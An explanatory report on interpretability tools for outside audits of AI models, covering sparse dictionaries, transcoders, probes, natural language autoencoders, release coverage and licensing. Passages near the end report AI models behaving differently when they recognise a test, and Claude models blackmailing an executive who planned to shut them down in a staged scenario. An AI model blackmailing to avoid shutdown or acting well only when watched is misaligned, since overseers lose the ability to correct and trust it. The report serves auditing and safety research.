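# Releasing and licensing interpretability tools for outside audits of AI models

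## What interpretability artifacts are and what an auditor needs to use them

A large language model computes its answers using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model rather than by writing rules. Nobody can tell from reading these numbers why the model gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and the reusable files and programs they make along the way are called interpretability artifacts. One kind turns a model's internal numbers into a list of concepts, another tests for a single property such as lying, and a recent kind produces a few paragraphs of English.

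Auditors are among the people who might reuse interpretability artifacts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an evidence-based examination in which a qualified party checks whether an organisation's information is accurate or whether the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. In a third-party audit, that party is outside the developer. Most such assessments today examine only the model's answers. Artifacts can help an auditor examine the model's internals as well, but only for certain models and on certain terms, because of how the artifacts work.

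### Activations and dictionaries

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers. After each layer, the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to, holds 2,048 numbers per token. A document of 1,000 tokens produces about 98 million of these numbers. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can record its activations. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders normally see only text.

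A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a network trained to rewrite a list of activations as a few active features out of many thousands. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) explains that SAEs rest on the hypothesis that many activations are sums of a small number of meaningful directions. If so, finding the right set of directions would make the activations readable.

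The card that Qwen published with one of its dictionaries gives enough detail to follow the arithmetic. Write x for the activation, E for the encoder matrix, D for the decoder matrix, and b and c for two lists of constants:

z = Top₁₀₀(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·z + c

The activation x has 2,048 entries. E has 131,072 rows, one per feature, so multiplying E by x gives every feature a score. Top₁₀₀ keeps the 100 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is the part an auditor wants, because a person can look through 100 active features. The decoder then uses z to estimate the original activation. Each feature has its own column of 2,048 numbers in D. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column by its score, adds up the results, and adds c to get the estimate, x̂. One layer's file holds about 537 million numbers. The files for all 48 layers hold nearly 26 billion, not far short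 of the number in the model itself.

Developers train a dictionary by adjusting E, D, b and c until the squared distance between x and x̂ is small over a large body of text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed the keep-the-largest rule for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it directly fixes the number of active features. The older method used a penalty that also shrank the scores. The *Gemma Scope* dictionaries instead use a separate cut-off for each feature, so the number of active features varies from token to token.

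This training doesn't name the features, so people add names afterwards. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A researcher can collect texts with and without some property and look for features that are more active on one set, or give another language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask for a short summary. In one of the Qwen team's cases, a model with an English prompt drifted into Chinese, and feature 6159, a Chinese-language feature, was highly active on the bad response. Suppressing it stopped the drift. This is an example of steering, which usually adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, h′ = h + αd, with a negative α to suppress the feature. Steering gives some check on a label, which is useful because a label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the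 end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader label "stop" still got a high score.

The rebuilt activation never exactly equals the original, and the apparent size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. *REINS-SAE* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average squared error of about 11% for its dictionaries on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues ran a more demanding test in which they replaced the real activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature dictionary. GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of its training compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, whose baseline is the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. An auditor who finds a fidelity figure on a card needs to know which baseline it uses.

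*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of dictionary quality and that narrower dictionaries miss some features entirely that wider ones capture. If an auditor finds an active feature that tracks deception, and its label holds up, that is some evidence of deception. Finding no such feature is only weak evidence of honesty, because the dictionary may have no entry for the concept, or the relevant signal may be in the part of the model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

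### Transcoders, attribution graphs and probes

Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a sub-network that transforms each token's numbers separately. A transcoder computes a sparse list of features from the MLP's input and uses them to predict the MLP's output. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, unlike a dictionary, which describes a state of the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which approximate one MLP each, from cross-layer transcoders, whose features also help predict the outputs of MLPs in later layers.

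Researchers imitate the step because the imitation is easier to trace. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. McDougall and colleagues explain that if a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features becomes linear, so simple arithmetic gives the influence of one on the other. Software can calculate these influences for a given prompt, discard the small ones and draw the rest as a network from the input to one output, called an attribution graph. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes such graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. Errors in the transcoders carry over to the graph, and holding attention fixed leaves out how the model selected the tokens it drew on. Anthropic's tools let a user test a graph by changing a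 feature's value and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Each graph covers a single prompt, so an auditor with a general question needs many of them.

Probes are much simpler. Someone collects labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, records the activations for each, and fits a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, σ(w·x + b), where σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. On the Qwen model above, a probe for one layer would need 2,049 numbers. Researchers also fit probes to dictionary features, often to test the dictionary. Gao and colleagues did so with one feature at a time on 61 yes-or-no tasks, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses up to five features on 113 tasks. The weakness of a probe is that it is trained only to separate the groups its maker labelled. If the dishonest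 statements in the training examples were also longer, the probe may detect length instead.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the fixed list of features with written descriptions of activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor do this accurately. The NLAs in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

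Anthropic's researchers used one while auditing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with untranslated replies.

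The finding came from the training data, though, and the NLA only indicated where to look. The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, and some are demonstrably false. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the themes are more reliable than the details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They treat the output as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means, which seems right for auditors too.

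### Why an artifact fits one model and one layer

Each dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* describes one layer of one model, because training arranges the directions inside each model differently and a dictionary's rows and columns are directions in that particular arrangement. The file format does little to prevent a mismatch. Four of the seven Qwen models in the release have activations of 2,048 numbers, so a dictionary for one of them would run on another's activations without an error message and return a list of active features, all wrongly labelled. An auditor could just as easily apply a dictionary to the wrong layer of the right model. Catalogue pages such as Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* therefore list every file by model and by the exact point where it attaches.

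Dictionaries sometimes work on close relatives of the model they were trained on. Developers usually make a chat model by further training a base model, which only continues text. Lieberum and colleagues put base-model dictionaries into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that they harmed its predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat version itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same for a different type of language model, except at the deepest layer. Dictionaries can also survive pruning, which deletes weights to make a model cheaper to run. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a Gemma 3 dictionary left 1.1% of the variation unexplained on the intact model. After half the weights were deleted, it left 2.4% unexplained with one pruning method and 7.7% with another. With the second method, the average number of active features also fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

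A dictionary that seems to work well on a related model may still be inadequate for an audit. Lieberum and colleagues also found that the base model's dictionaries rebuilt the chat model's activations less faithfully than the effect on predictions suggested. They guess that chat training mostly reweights old features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next word, but an auditor may care about those new features. For unrelated models, researchers first have to learn a translation between the two sets of activations, as in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025).

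### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs the artifact, activations from the model and layer it fits, and legal permission to use both and publish the results.

An auditor who has the artifact still needs the model's activations. The *REINS-SAE* release contains the dictionary files but no language model, and Qwen's example code has to load the base model and run text through it to get activations for the dictionary. Anyone with enough hardware can do this for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer decides who gets access. Gao and colleagues released a viewer that let outsiders browse the features of their GPT-4 dictionary, but nobody outside OpenAI could use it to check what GPT-4 computes on a new prompt. NLAs are harder still to release for a closed model, because both halves start as copies of the model under study and releasing them would mean releasing something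 very close to the model.

Auditors also need permission to use the artifacts, and they may need it from more than one source. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 3 models under Google's own terms and the transcoders that fit them under a standard Creative Commons licence. The researchers used another set of transcoders with its author's individual permission. Qwen's card has a clause against using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, and it reserves the final interpretation to the project owner. It is not obvious whether a paid steering test for a commercial client would breach that clause. Auditors who are allowed to use the tools may still not be free to publish their results. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who share non-public information with assessors usually do so under private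 contracts, and can substantially influence what the assessors publish and when.

### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a paper that argues for deeper access, supply most of the vocabulary for what an auditor can see:

- Black-box access means sending the system inputs and seeing its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words or some of the activations.
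- White-box access is access to everything inside the model, including the weights, with the freedom to retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues add a category called de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. It is the most permissive form of what others call structured access, where approved analyses run through a controlled interface.

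The term "grey-box" needs care because sources define it differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say a black-box evaluator may see a model's written-out reasoning, while Brundage and colleagues classify that access as grey-box. An auditor reported to have had grey-box access may therefore have read some reasoning text but never seen an activation. Definitions of white-box access also differ. Brundage and colleagues include the training data, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that it is typically left out, and treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit.

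The access an auditor needs depends on the interpretability artifact and how they use it. Reading a dictionary or running a finished probe takes only the activations at the right layer, so grey-box access that returns them is enough. Steering requires the ability to change activations as well as see them. Attribution graphs require calculations throughout the network, and training a new NLA requires the weights or a developer willing to do the training. Confirming the NLA's suggestion about the Russian replies required outside-the-box access, in this case to the training data.

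### Who the auditors are

Which of the three needs is hardest to meet depends on the auditor. Auditors hired or invited by a developer can get activations from a closed model if their contract provides for it, but they struggle to get enough time, stay independent and control what they publish. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Independent researchers have no such contract. They choose their own questions and publish what they like, within the terms of the licences, but they can mostly study the internals of only open-weight models.

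A company that deploys someone else's open-weight model on its own machines has full white-box access. However, it has often modified the model, so a published dictionary may no longer fit well. Its use is also commercial, which some license terms restrict. A company that buys access to a closed model usually has black-box access and whatever documents the developer provides.

Regulators seldom do the technical work of an audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that governments typically set standards and enforce them after a violation. The same paper argues for leaving audits to private firms, which can pay specialists more, grow faster and spread authority more widely. A regulator therefore mostly reads other people's findings, and it needs to know which artifact an auditor used, on which version of the model and with what access, because a feature label in a report means little without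 these details.

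## Finding out what has been released, and for which models

An auditor who wants to look inside a model first has to find out whether anyone has published an artifact that fits it. The best place to start is probably Neuronpedia, a website from Decode Research where people can browse and try artifacts. In October 2026 its front page listed 35 releases and 40 models. Anyone can download the weights of all 40 models, which range from GPT-2 Small, published by OpenAI in 2019, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The list doesn't include any version of Claude or Gemini, or any of the GPT models that OpenAI sells.

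Neuronpedia hosts only part of what exists. *Qwen-Scope* has 544 dictionaries in 14 sets, each set covering every layer of its model. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed the site's newest dictionaries, including three of the 544, each for a middle layer of a different model. For any other layer, an auditor has to go to Hugging Face, the site where most developers share model files. Individuals post artifacts there too. For example, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, but it was trained only on code, so it may lack features that matter in ordinary conversation. Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has also run a crowdsourced map of tools, papers and replications. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that they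 and others kept asking what the latest tools were.

### What each publisher has released

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete set. It covers ten models, the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three points in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) and transcoders for every MLP. At four depths in each model, they trained additional tools, including crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers at once, and residual-stream dictionaries with a million features. For the chat models, they further trained the base-model dictionaries on Gemma's replies to prompts from two public chat datasets. This partly fixes the problem that a base-model dictionary can miss what chat training adds.

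Cross-layer transcoders are the artifact best suited to tracing a computation through a whole model, but they exist only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. This is presumably because a transcoder's size grows with the square of the number of layers. They are therefore missing for the larger models, which are most worth auditing.

In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind advises most people looking for features linked to a behaviour to use the residual-stream dictionaries with about 262,000 features. For attribution graphs, it suggests smaller transcoders, with 16,000 features, because the computation required rises quickly. It also says the team has given fundamental research on dictionaries a lower priority, which may explain why the Gemma Scope documentation lists sets for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 but not for the newer Gemma 4.

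Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models. Six are base models, which companies rarely deploy without further training, and the seventh is the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B. Alibaba Cloud says the team trained the dictionaries on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' own in-house pretraining data. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their GPT-4 dictionary, though it also had far more features. Outsiders can't tell which subjects the half-billion tokens covered, so they can't predict which concepts the dictionaries had little chance to learn.

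Anthropic has no open-weight models, so it publishes its methods with artifacts for other companies' models. In May 2025 it released a circuit tracer, which draws attribution graphs. The first examples used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and the transcoders for Gemma came from Google's first Gemma Scope. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later update lets people run the tracer on any model in Transformers, a widely used software library, once they have written a simple mapping of the model's parts. They also need transcoders for that model.

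Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) came with training code and finished NLAs for several open models. As of May 2026, Neuronpedia ran two of these NLAs, one for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and one for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say at some later point. Write h for the activation at a given layer. J is a matrix that estimates how a small change to h would change the activation near the end of the model, averaged over sample texts. W is the model's own matrix for scoring every token in its vocabulary:

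p = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every entry in the result is already a word or part of one, so nobody has to label it. J is also fairly small. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, it is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with about 17 million numbers per layer, around a thirtieth the size of the Qwen dictionary described earlier. Estimating each lens in another collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, took only 25 prompts. The main limitation, as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, is that the lens helps people find what a model is representing but reveals little about how the model computed it.

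OpenAI has published less that an auditor could use. It released a dictionary for GPT-2 Small in 2024. In April 2026 it worked with Neuronpedia on a viewer for a weight-sparse transformer, a model trained with most of its weights forced to zero so that people can follow the remaining connections. OpenAI trained this model only on Python code. Lin and colleagues warn researchers to be careful with the release because nobody has fully validated it.

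Meta's researchers have published transcoders that load directly into the circuit tracer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released dictionaries for two Llama models and uses the same dictionaries in its own service, Ember. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, has published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. It also trained a sparse replacement for attention, so attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B can now show how the model selected the earlier tokens it used. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and several individuals made most of the other recent dictionaries.

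| Publisher | Date | Artifact | Models and layers | Missing or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Gemma Scope 2: dictionaries, transcoders, crosscoders | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat; every layer | Cross-layer transcoders above 1B; anything for Gemini |
| Alibaba Cloud | April 2026 | Qwen-Scope: 14 dictionary sets | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models; every layer | Training text; chat versions of six models |
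| Anthropic | May 2025 | Circuit tracer | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at launch | Transcoders for Claude |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | NLA code and trained NLAs | Several open models, including Gemma 3 27B (layer 41) and Llama 3.3 70B (layer 53) | NLAs for Claude |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Jacobian lens code and demo | Open-weight models | Lenses for Claude |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Dictionary | GPT-2 Small | The GPT-4 dictionary |
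| OpenAI | April 2026 | Viewer for a weight-sparse transformer | One Python-only research model; MLPs | Anything for its commercial models |
| Meta | By April 2026 | Transcoders | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None stated |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Dictionaries | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.3 70B (layer 50) | Some features, which Goodfire removed |
| OpenMOSS | 2024 to 2026 | Dictionaries, transcoders, attention modules | Llama 3.1 8B; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B; Qwen3-1.7B | None stated |
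| EleutherAI | Undated | Dictionaries | Llama 3.1 8B | None stated |
| Andy Arditi | September 2025 | Dictionaries | gpt-oss-20b, including layer 11 | None stated |
| David Chanin | May and June 2026 | Dictionaries | Olmo 3 7B (layer 16); Gemma 4 E2B (17), E4B (21) and 31B (30) | Other layers |
| Bartosz Cywiński | May 2026 | Dictionary | Olmo 3 32B (layer 32) | Other layers |

Open weights make artifacts possible, but the developer may not supply any. Google and Alibaba are the only large developers in the table with full sets for their own models. Goodfire, OpenMOSS and EleutherAI made most of the dictionaries for Meta's Llama models, and individuals made the ones for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.

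Gemma 4 also depends on individuals for its interpretability tools. Besides Chanin's three dictionaries, it has the lenses in *jspace lenses* and an experimental NLA that Caleb DeLeeuw trained on a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory. What individuals cover depends on their interests and how much computing they can get. Two of the Qwen 3.5 dictionaries in Lin and Chanin's list exist because the cloud company Modal donated the computing.

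Although probes are among the easiest artifacts to make, none of the 35 release titles on Neuronpedia is for a deception probe. This may be because anyone with labelled examples can fit a probe quickly, so people share the examples and the code instead. An auditor who wants a ready-made probe with known error rates will have trouble finding one there.

### What developers publish about closed models

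No developer appears to have released a dictionary, probe or NLA for a closed model that is on sale. Developers publish methods and selected results instead. For example, Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. It reported finding such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

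Anthropic used the Jacobian lens on a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked near the top of the lens's output while the model was still reading the scenario's emails. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the unmodified runs, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to those words.

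An auditor should know about both results, because they suggest that good behaviour in a test may partly depend on the model recognising the test. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurements on Claude, try other scenarios or count how often the NLA descriptions were wrong.

Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku let outsiders see more. When the two papers came out in March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described them as web pages with interactive diagrams. A reader can open the graph for a prompt that Anthropic chose, follow the connections between features, and look at each feature. For example, Anthropic reports similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, and a reader can check whether the graphs support that interpretation.

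The reader can't enter a prompt in a fourth language, though, or change a feature and see whether the answer changes, because both require Haiku's weights and the transcoder that Anthropic trained for it. The published graphs also don't show how often the method failed on other prompts. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku with newer models, so even a reader who studies these graphs thoroughly learns little about the models customers use now. OpenAI's viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary has similar limits.

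Developers have practical as well as commercial reasons to hold back artifacts for closed models. Publishing an NLA would come close to publishing the model, and a published probe might help people design inputs that avoid detection. A dictionary reveals much less but is of little use without the model's activations. Developers can still let auditors use the artifacts on the developers' own machines.

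### How long auditors wait for an artifact

Some open models had dictionaries within about a month of release. Google released the first Gemma 2 models in June 2024, and Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues announced the first Gemma Scope on 31 July in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (2024). OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Arditi's dictionaries followed in September, according to Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b*.

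Other dictionaries took much longer to appear. Olmo 3 7B came out in November 2025, and Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1025-7B* dates Chanin's dictionary, which covers one layer, to May 2026. Alibaba published Qwen-Scope in April 2026, a year after the first Qwen3 models. Individuals were slightly faster than Alibaba with Qwen3.5, since *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* mentions a March 2026 dictionary for the 9-billion-parameter version. That dictionary was trained on about 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Alibaba used.

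Files can also appear well before an auditor can easily use them. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 is dated September. At the end of January 2026, Chanin and colleagues reported that the dictionary weights were final but that Neuronpedia was still uploading labels for some models. Goodfire published its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary in January 2025, and Neuronpedia added it ten months later, as Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes. An auditor can work with an unlabelled dictionary, but doing so takes more time and skill than searching for a label.

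The wait is now much shorter for artifacts that need little or no training. Anthropic published the Jacobian lens on 6 July 2026, and within days Neuronpedia offered fitted lenses for 36 open models. HeadVis, Anthropic's viewer for attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in each layer), covers 37. NLAs need much more training, which involves reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. An auditor who needs to examine a new open model this month will probably have a lens, may have a dictionary for one middle layer, and is unlikely to have an NLA.

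The methods also change quickly. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, an index of the site's announcements, lists an improved Jacobian lens in mid-October 2026, three months after the original.

### How far the best-covered models trail the leading ones

Gemma 3 27B probably has the widest range of released tools of any open model. An auditor can apply dictionaries, transcoders, crosscoders, an NLA and a Jacobian lens to the same conversation and see whether the results agree. But the model dates from March 2025 and trailed the leading closed models even then. Unlike today's leading closed models, it has no separate mode for reasoning at length before it answers. Llama 3.3 70B is older, from December 2024. Anthropic published NLAs for both models in May 2026, after it had already used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

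Age is only a rough measure of capability, but size doesn't help much as an alternative because the developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts. Among open models, coverage decreases with size. The largest model with a dictionary in the table has 70 billion parameters. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has lenses for larger models, including a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with about 280 billion. Neuronpedia's list includes none of the largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

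Qwen3.5-27B is a newer model than Gemma 3, and Alibaba's dictionaries for it fit the chat version and cover all 64 layers. An auditor who mainly wants to practise on a recent model might reasonably prefer it, but would have fewer kinds of artifact to check against each other.

The gap matters because some behaviour that auditors care about may appear only in more capable models. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic notes that earlier Claude models sometimes threatened the executive, while Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the situation was staged. An auditor who has practised only on models that rarely notice tests won't have had to work out whether a model behaves well in general or only when it thinks it is being tested.

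### What a result on an open model says about a closed one

A result on an open model shows that the method can work and lets outsiders study how it fails. Anyone can run the Gemma NLA on texts they have written and count how often it invents a detail. If it does so regularly, they have reason to expect the same from an NLA for a closed model. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude also invent details, and such failures probably carry over because all NLAs share the same training objective.

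Success rates are less likely to carry over. Neuronpedia tried an NLA that Andy Xu had trained for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts. The team could not use it to reproduce more complex findings such as planning in poetry, where Anthropic's NLA had shown Claude Opus 4.6 choosing a rhyme in advance. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or its NLA may be unable to describe the plan. Either way, we can infer very little from the result about what an NLA would find in Claude. Neuronpedia also noticed that edits made with the Jacobian lens were easy to overdo on smaller models, so settings that work on one model may be wrong for another.

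Differences in architecture add to the uncertainty. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. The *J-lens / R-lens* collection had to adapt one type of lens for these models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one of the Qwen models, it tested several variants and kept the ones that gave the clearest output. For the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, it used only the basic version. An outsider usually doesn't know a closed model's architecture in enough detail to say which adaptations it would need.

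Researchers can sometimes use an artifact built for one model on another. Lin and Chanin describe an experiment by Francesco Zaffino, who mapped one model's activations onto another's so that the second model's NLA could explain the first model's dictionary features. This could help with open models that have no NLA. It doesn't let an auditor examine a closed model, because learning the mapping requires activations from both models.

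Open models are more directly useful for checking that someone has implemented a method correctly. During the development of *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, four mistakes about conventions each produced plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a lens that someone else had published revealed them. One of the conventions was that "layer" means the residual stream as it leaves a layer. Layer numbering also varies. McDougall and colleagues count Gemma's layers from 0, while the *Qwen-Scope* paper counts Qwen's from 1.

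Nobody outside the developer can make that comparison for a closed model, because it has no published lens. An auditor could ask the developer to run the same code on an open model first and show that it reproduces the published lens. This would rule out a type of mistake that is otherwise very hard to see, though it wouldn't prove that the method works equally well on the closed model.

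## Choosing and reading a licence

An auditor who has found a dictionary for the right model and layer still needs permission to use it. Usually two licences apply, one for the dictionary and one for the model, and the auditor has only the rights that both grant. A typical audit needs five:

- running the model and the artifact
- modifying them, for example by retraining a dictionary on a company's customised version of the model
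- using them for pay
- sharing them with a client or regulator who wants to repeat the analysis
- publishing the findings, including criticism of the developer

With open models, publishing test results causes the fewest licensing problems. Google's terms for Gemma, Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's licence for one of its larger Qwen models contain no clause against it, unlike some commercial database licences.

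Sharing needs more care, because "distribution" can mean more than sending a file. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, count offering Gemma over the web as distribution. If an audit firm builds a web page where a regulator can try prompts on Gemma, the firm has distributed the model. It must give the regulator a copy of Google's terms and include Google's use restrictions in its agreement with the regulator.

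### How artifact and model licences combine

Google's dictionaries for Gemma have a freer licence than Gemma itself. McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they give credit. The first Gemma Scope has the same licence. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 come under Google's own terms, and Gemma 4 has a separate licence. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) calls Gemma an "open model" rather than "open source" because users have to accept conditions.

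An auditor can therefore email a client a Gemma Scope dictionary with a one-line attribution. Sending Gemma as well means adding Google's terms, a notice file and a label on every changed file, so it is simpler to send only the dictionary and let the client download Gemma from Google. The termination clause is harder to work around. If an auditor breaches the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the auditor must then delete every copy of Gemma, which would be awkward if they have to keep evidence for years.

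The use restrictions could also affect ordinary safety tests. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars people from using Gemma to "perform or facilitate dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". An auditor might ask Gemma for instructions for making an illegal drug to see whether it refuses. Google would be unlikely to object to this test, but if Gemma complies, it has produced the kind of text the policy is meant to prevent.

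Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, is listed under the same licence as the model, so an auditor has only one set of rules to read. Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) allows commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model came out needs separate permission from Meta. No audit firm is that large, but a client might be. Anyone who passes the material on must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". As with Gemma, anyone who breaches the licence may have to delete everything.

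*Qwen-Scope* is more restricted than the models it describes. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, according to OpenDatalab's (2025) notice for a model it derived from Qwen3. The cards for the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries list the licence as "other", name it "qwen" and link to a LICENSE file. They also include the caution against interfering with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes. The caution also forbids using the tools to "fabricate, generate, and disseminate" harmful information, such as violent or discriminatory content.

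The first prohibition depends on the purpose of the work and doesn't mention payment. A paid audit can be scientific research, and reading features doesn't interfere with anything. Whether an auditor may steer a model for a client is less certain, because steering deliberately changes what the model does. The second prohibition is also open to argument, because it joins generating and disseminating with "and". An auditor who privately steers a model into writing discriminatory text has generated it without disseminating it, but printing an example in a report does both.

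Anyone who violates the caution loses authorization automatically, whereas Google and Meta have to decide to terminate. An auditor could therefore lose permission without knowing it. Alibaba also has the right of final interpretation, so it could decide what "interfere" means after the audit is over. Alibaba Cloud advertises Qwen-Scope as a way to "actively 'improve'" models during inference and training, and invites people to find new uses, which is some evidence that the company didn't intend a strict reading. An auditor could cite the advertisement in a dispute, but it doesn't change the terms of the licence.

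The licence name "qwen" doesn't show which text applies. It could mean Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), written for Qwen2.5-72B. That agreement resembles Meta's licence, with a limit of 100 million monthly users for commercial products, and it gives the courts of Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction. But it defines "Qwen" as large language models and their associated software, which doesn't obviously include a dictionary. It also lets Alibaba choose whether to terminate the licence, which conflicts with the automatic termination described on the cards. An auditor should open the LICENSE file in the exact repository, save a dated copy and ask Alibaba about any conflict with the card.

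Two models from the same family and generation can also have different licences, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports. The larger of the two Qwen models has a custom licence with a $50 million revenue limit for companies that sell competing model-hosting or coding services, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). An audit firm probably isn't such a company, but it would have to check.

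### Whether a dictionary counts as a derivative

Many licences set conditions on derivatives, meaning new works made from the original. If a dictionary trained on Gemma's activations is a derivative of Gemma, its maker has to pass on Google's use restrictions and can't simply release it under CC BY. Google could choose CC BY for Gemma Scope because it can license its own work as it likes. That choice isn't a precedent for people who accept Google's terms, because the conditions bind them.

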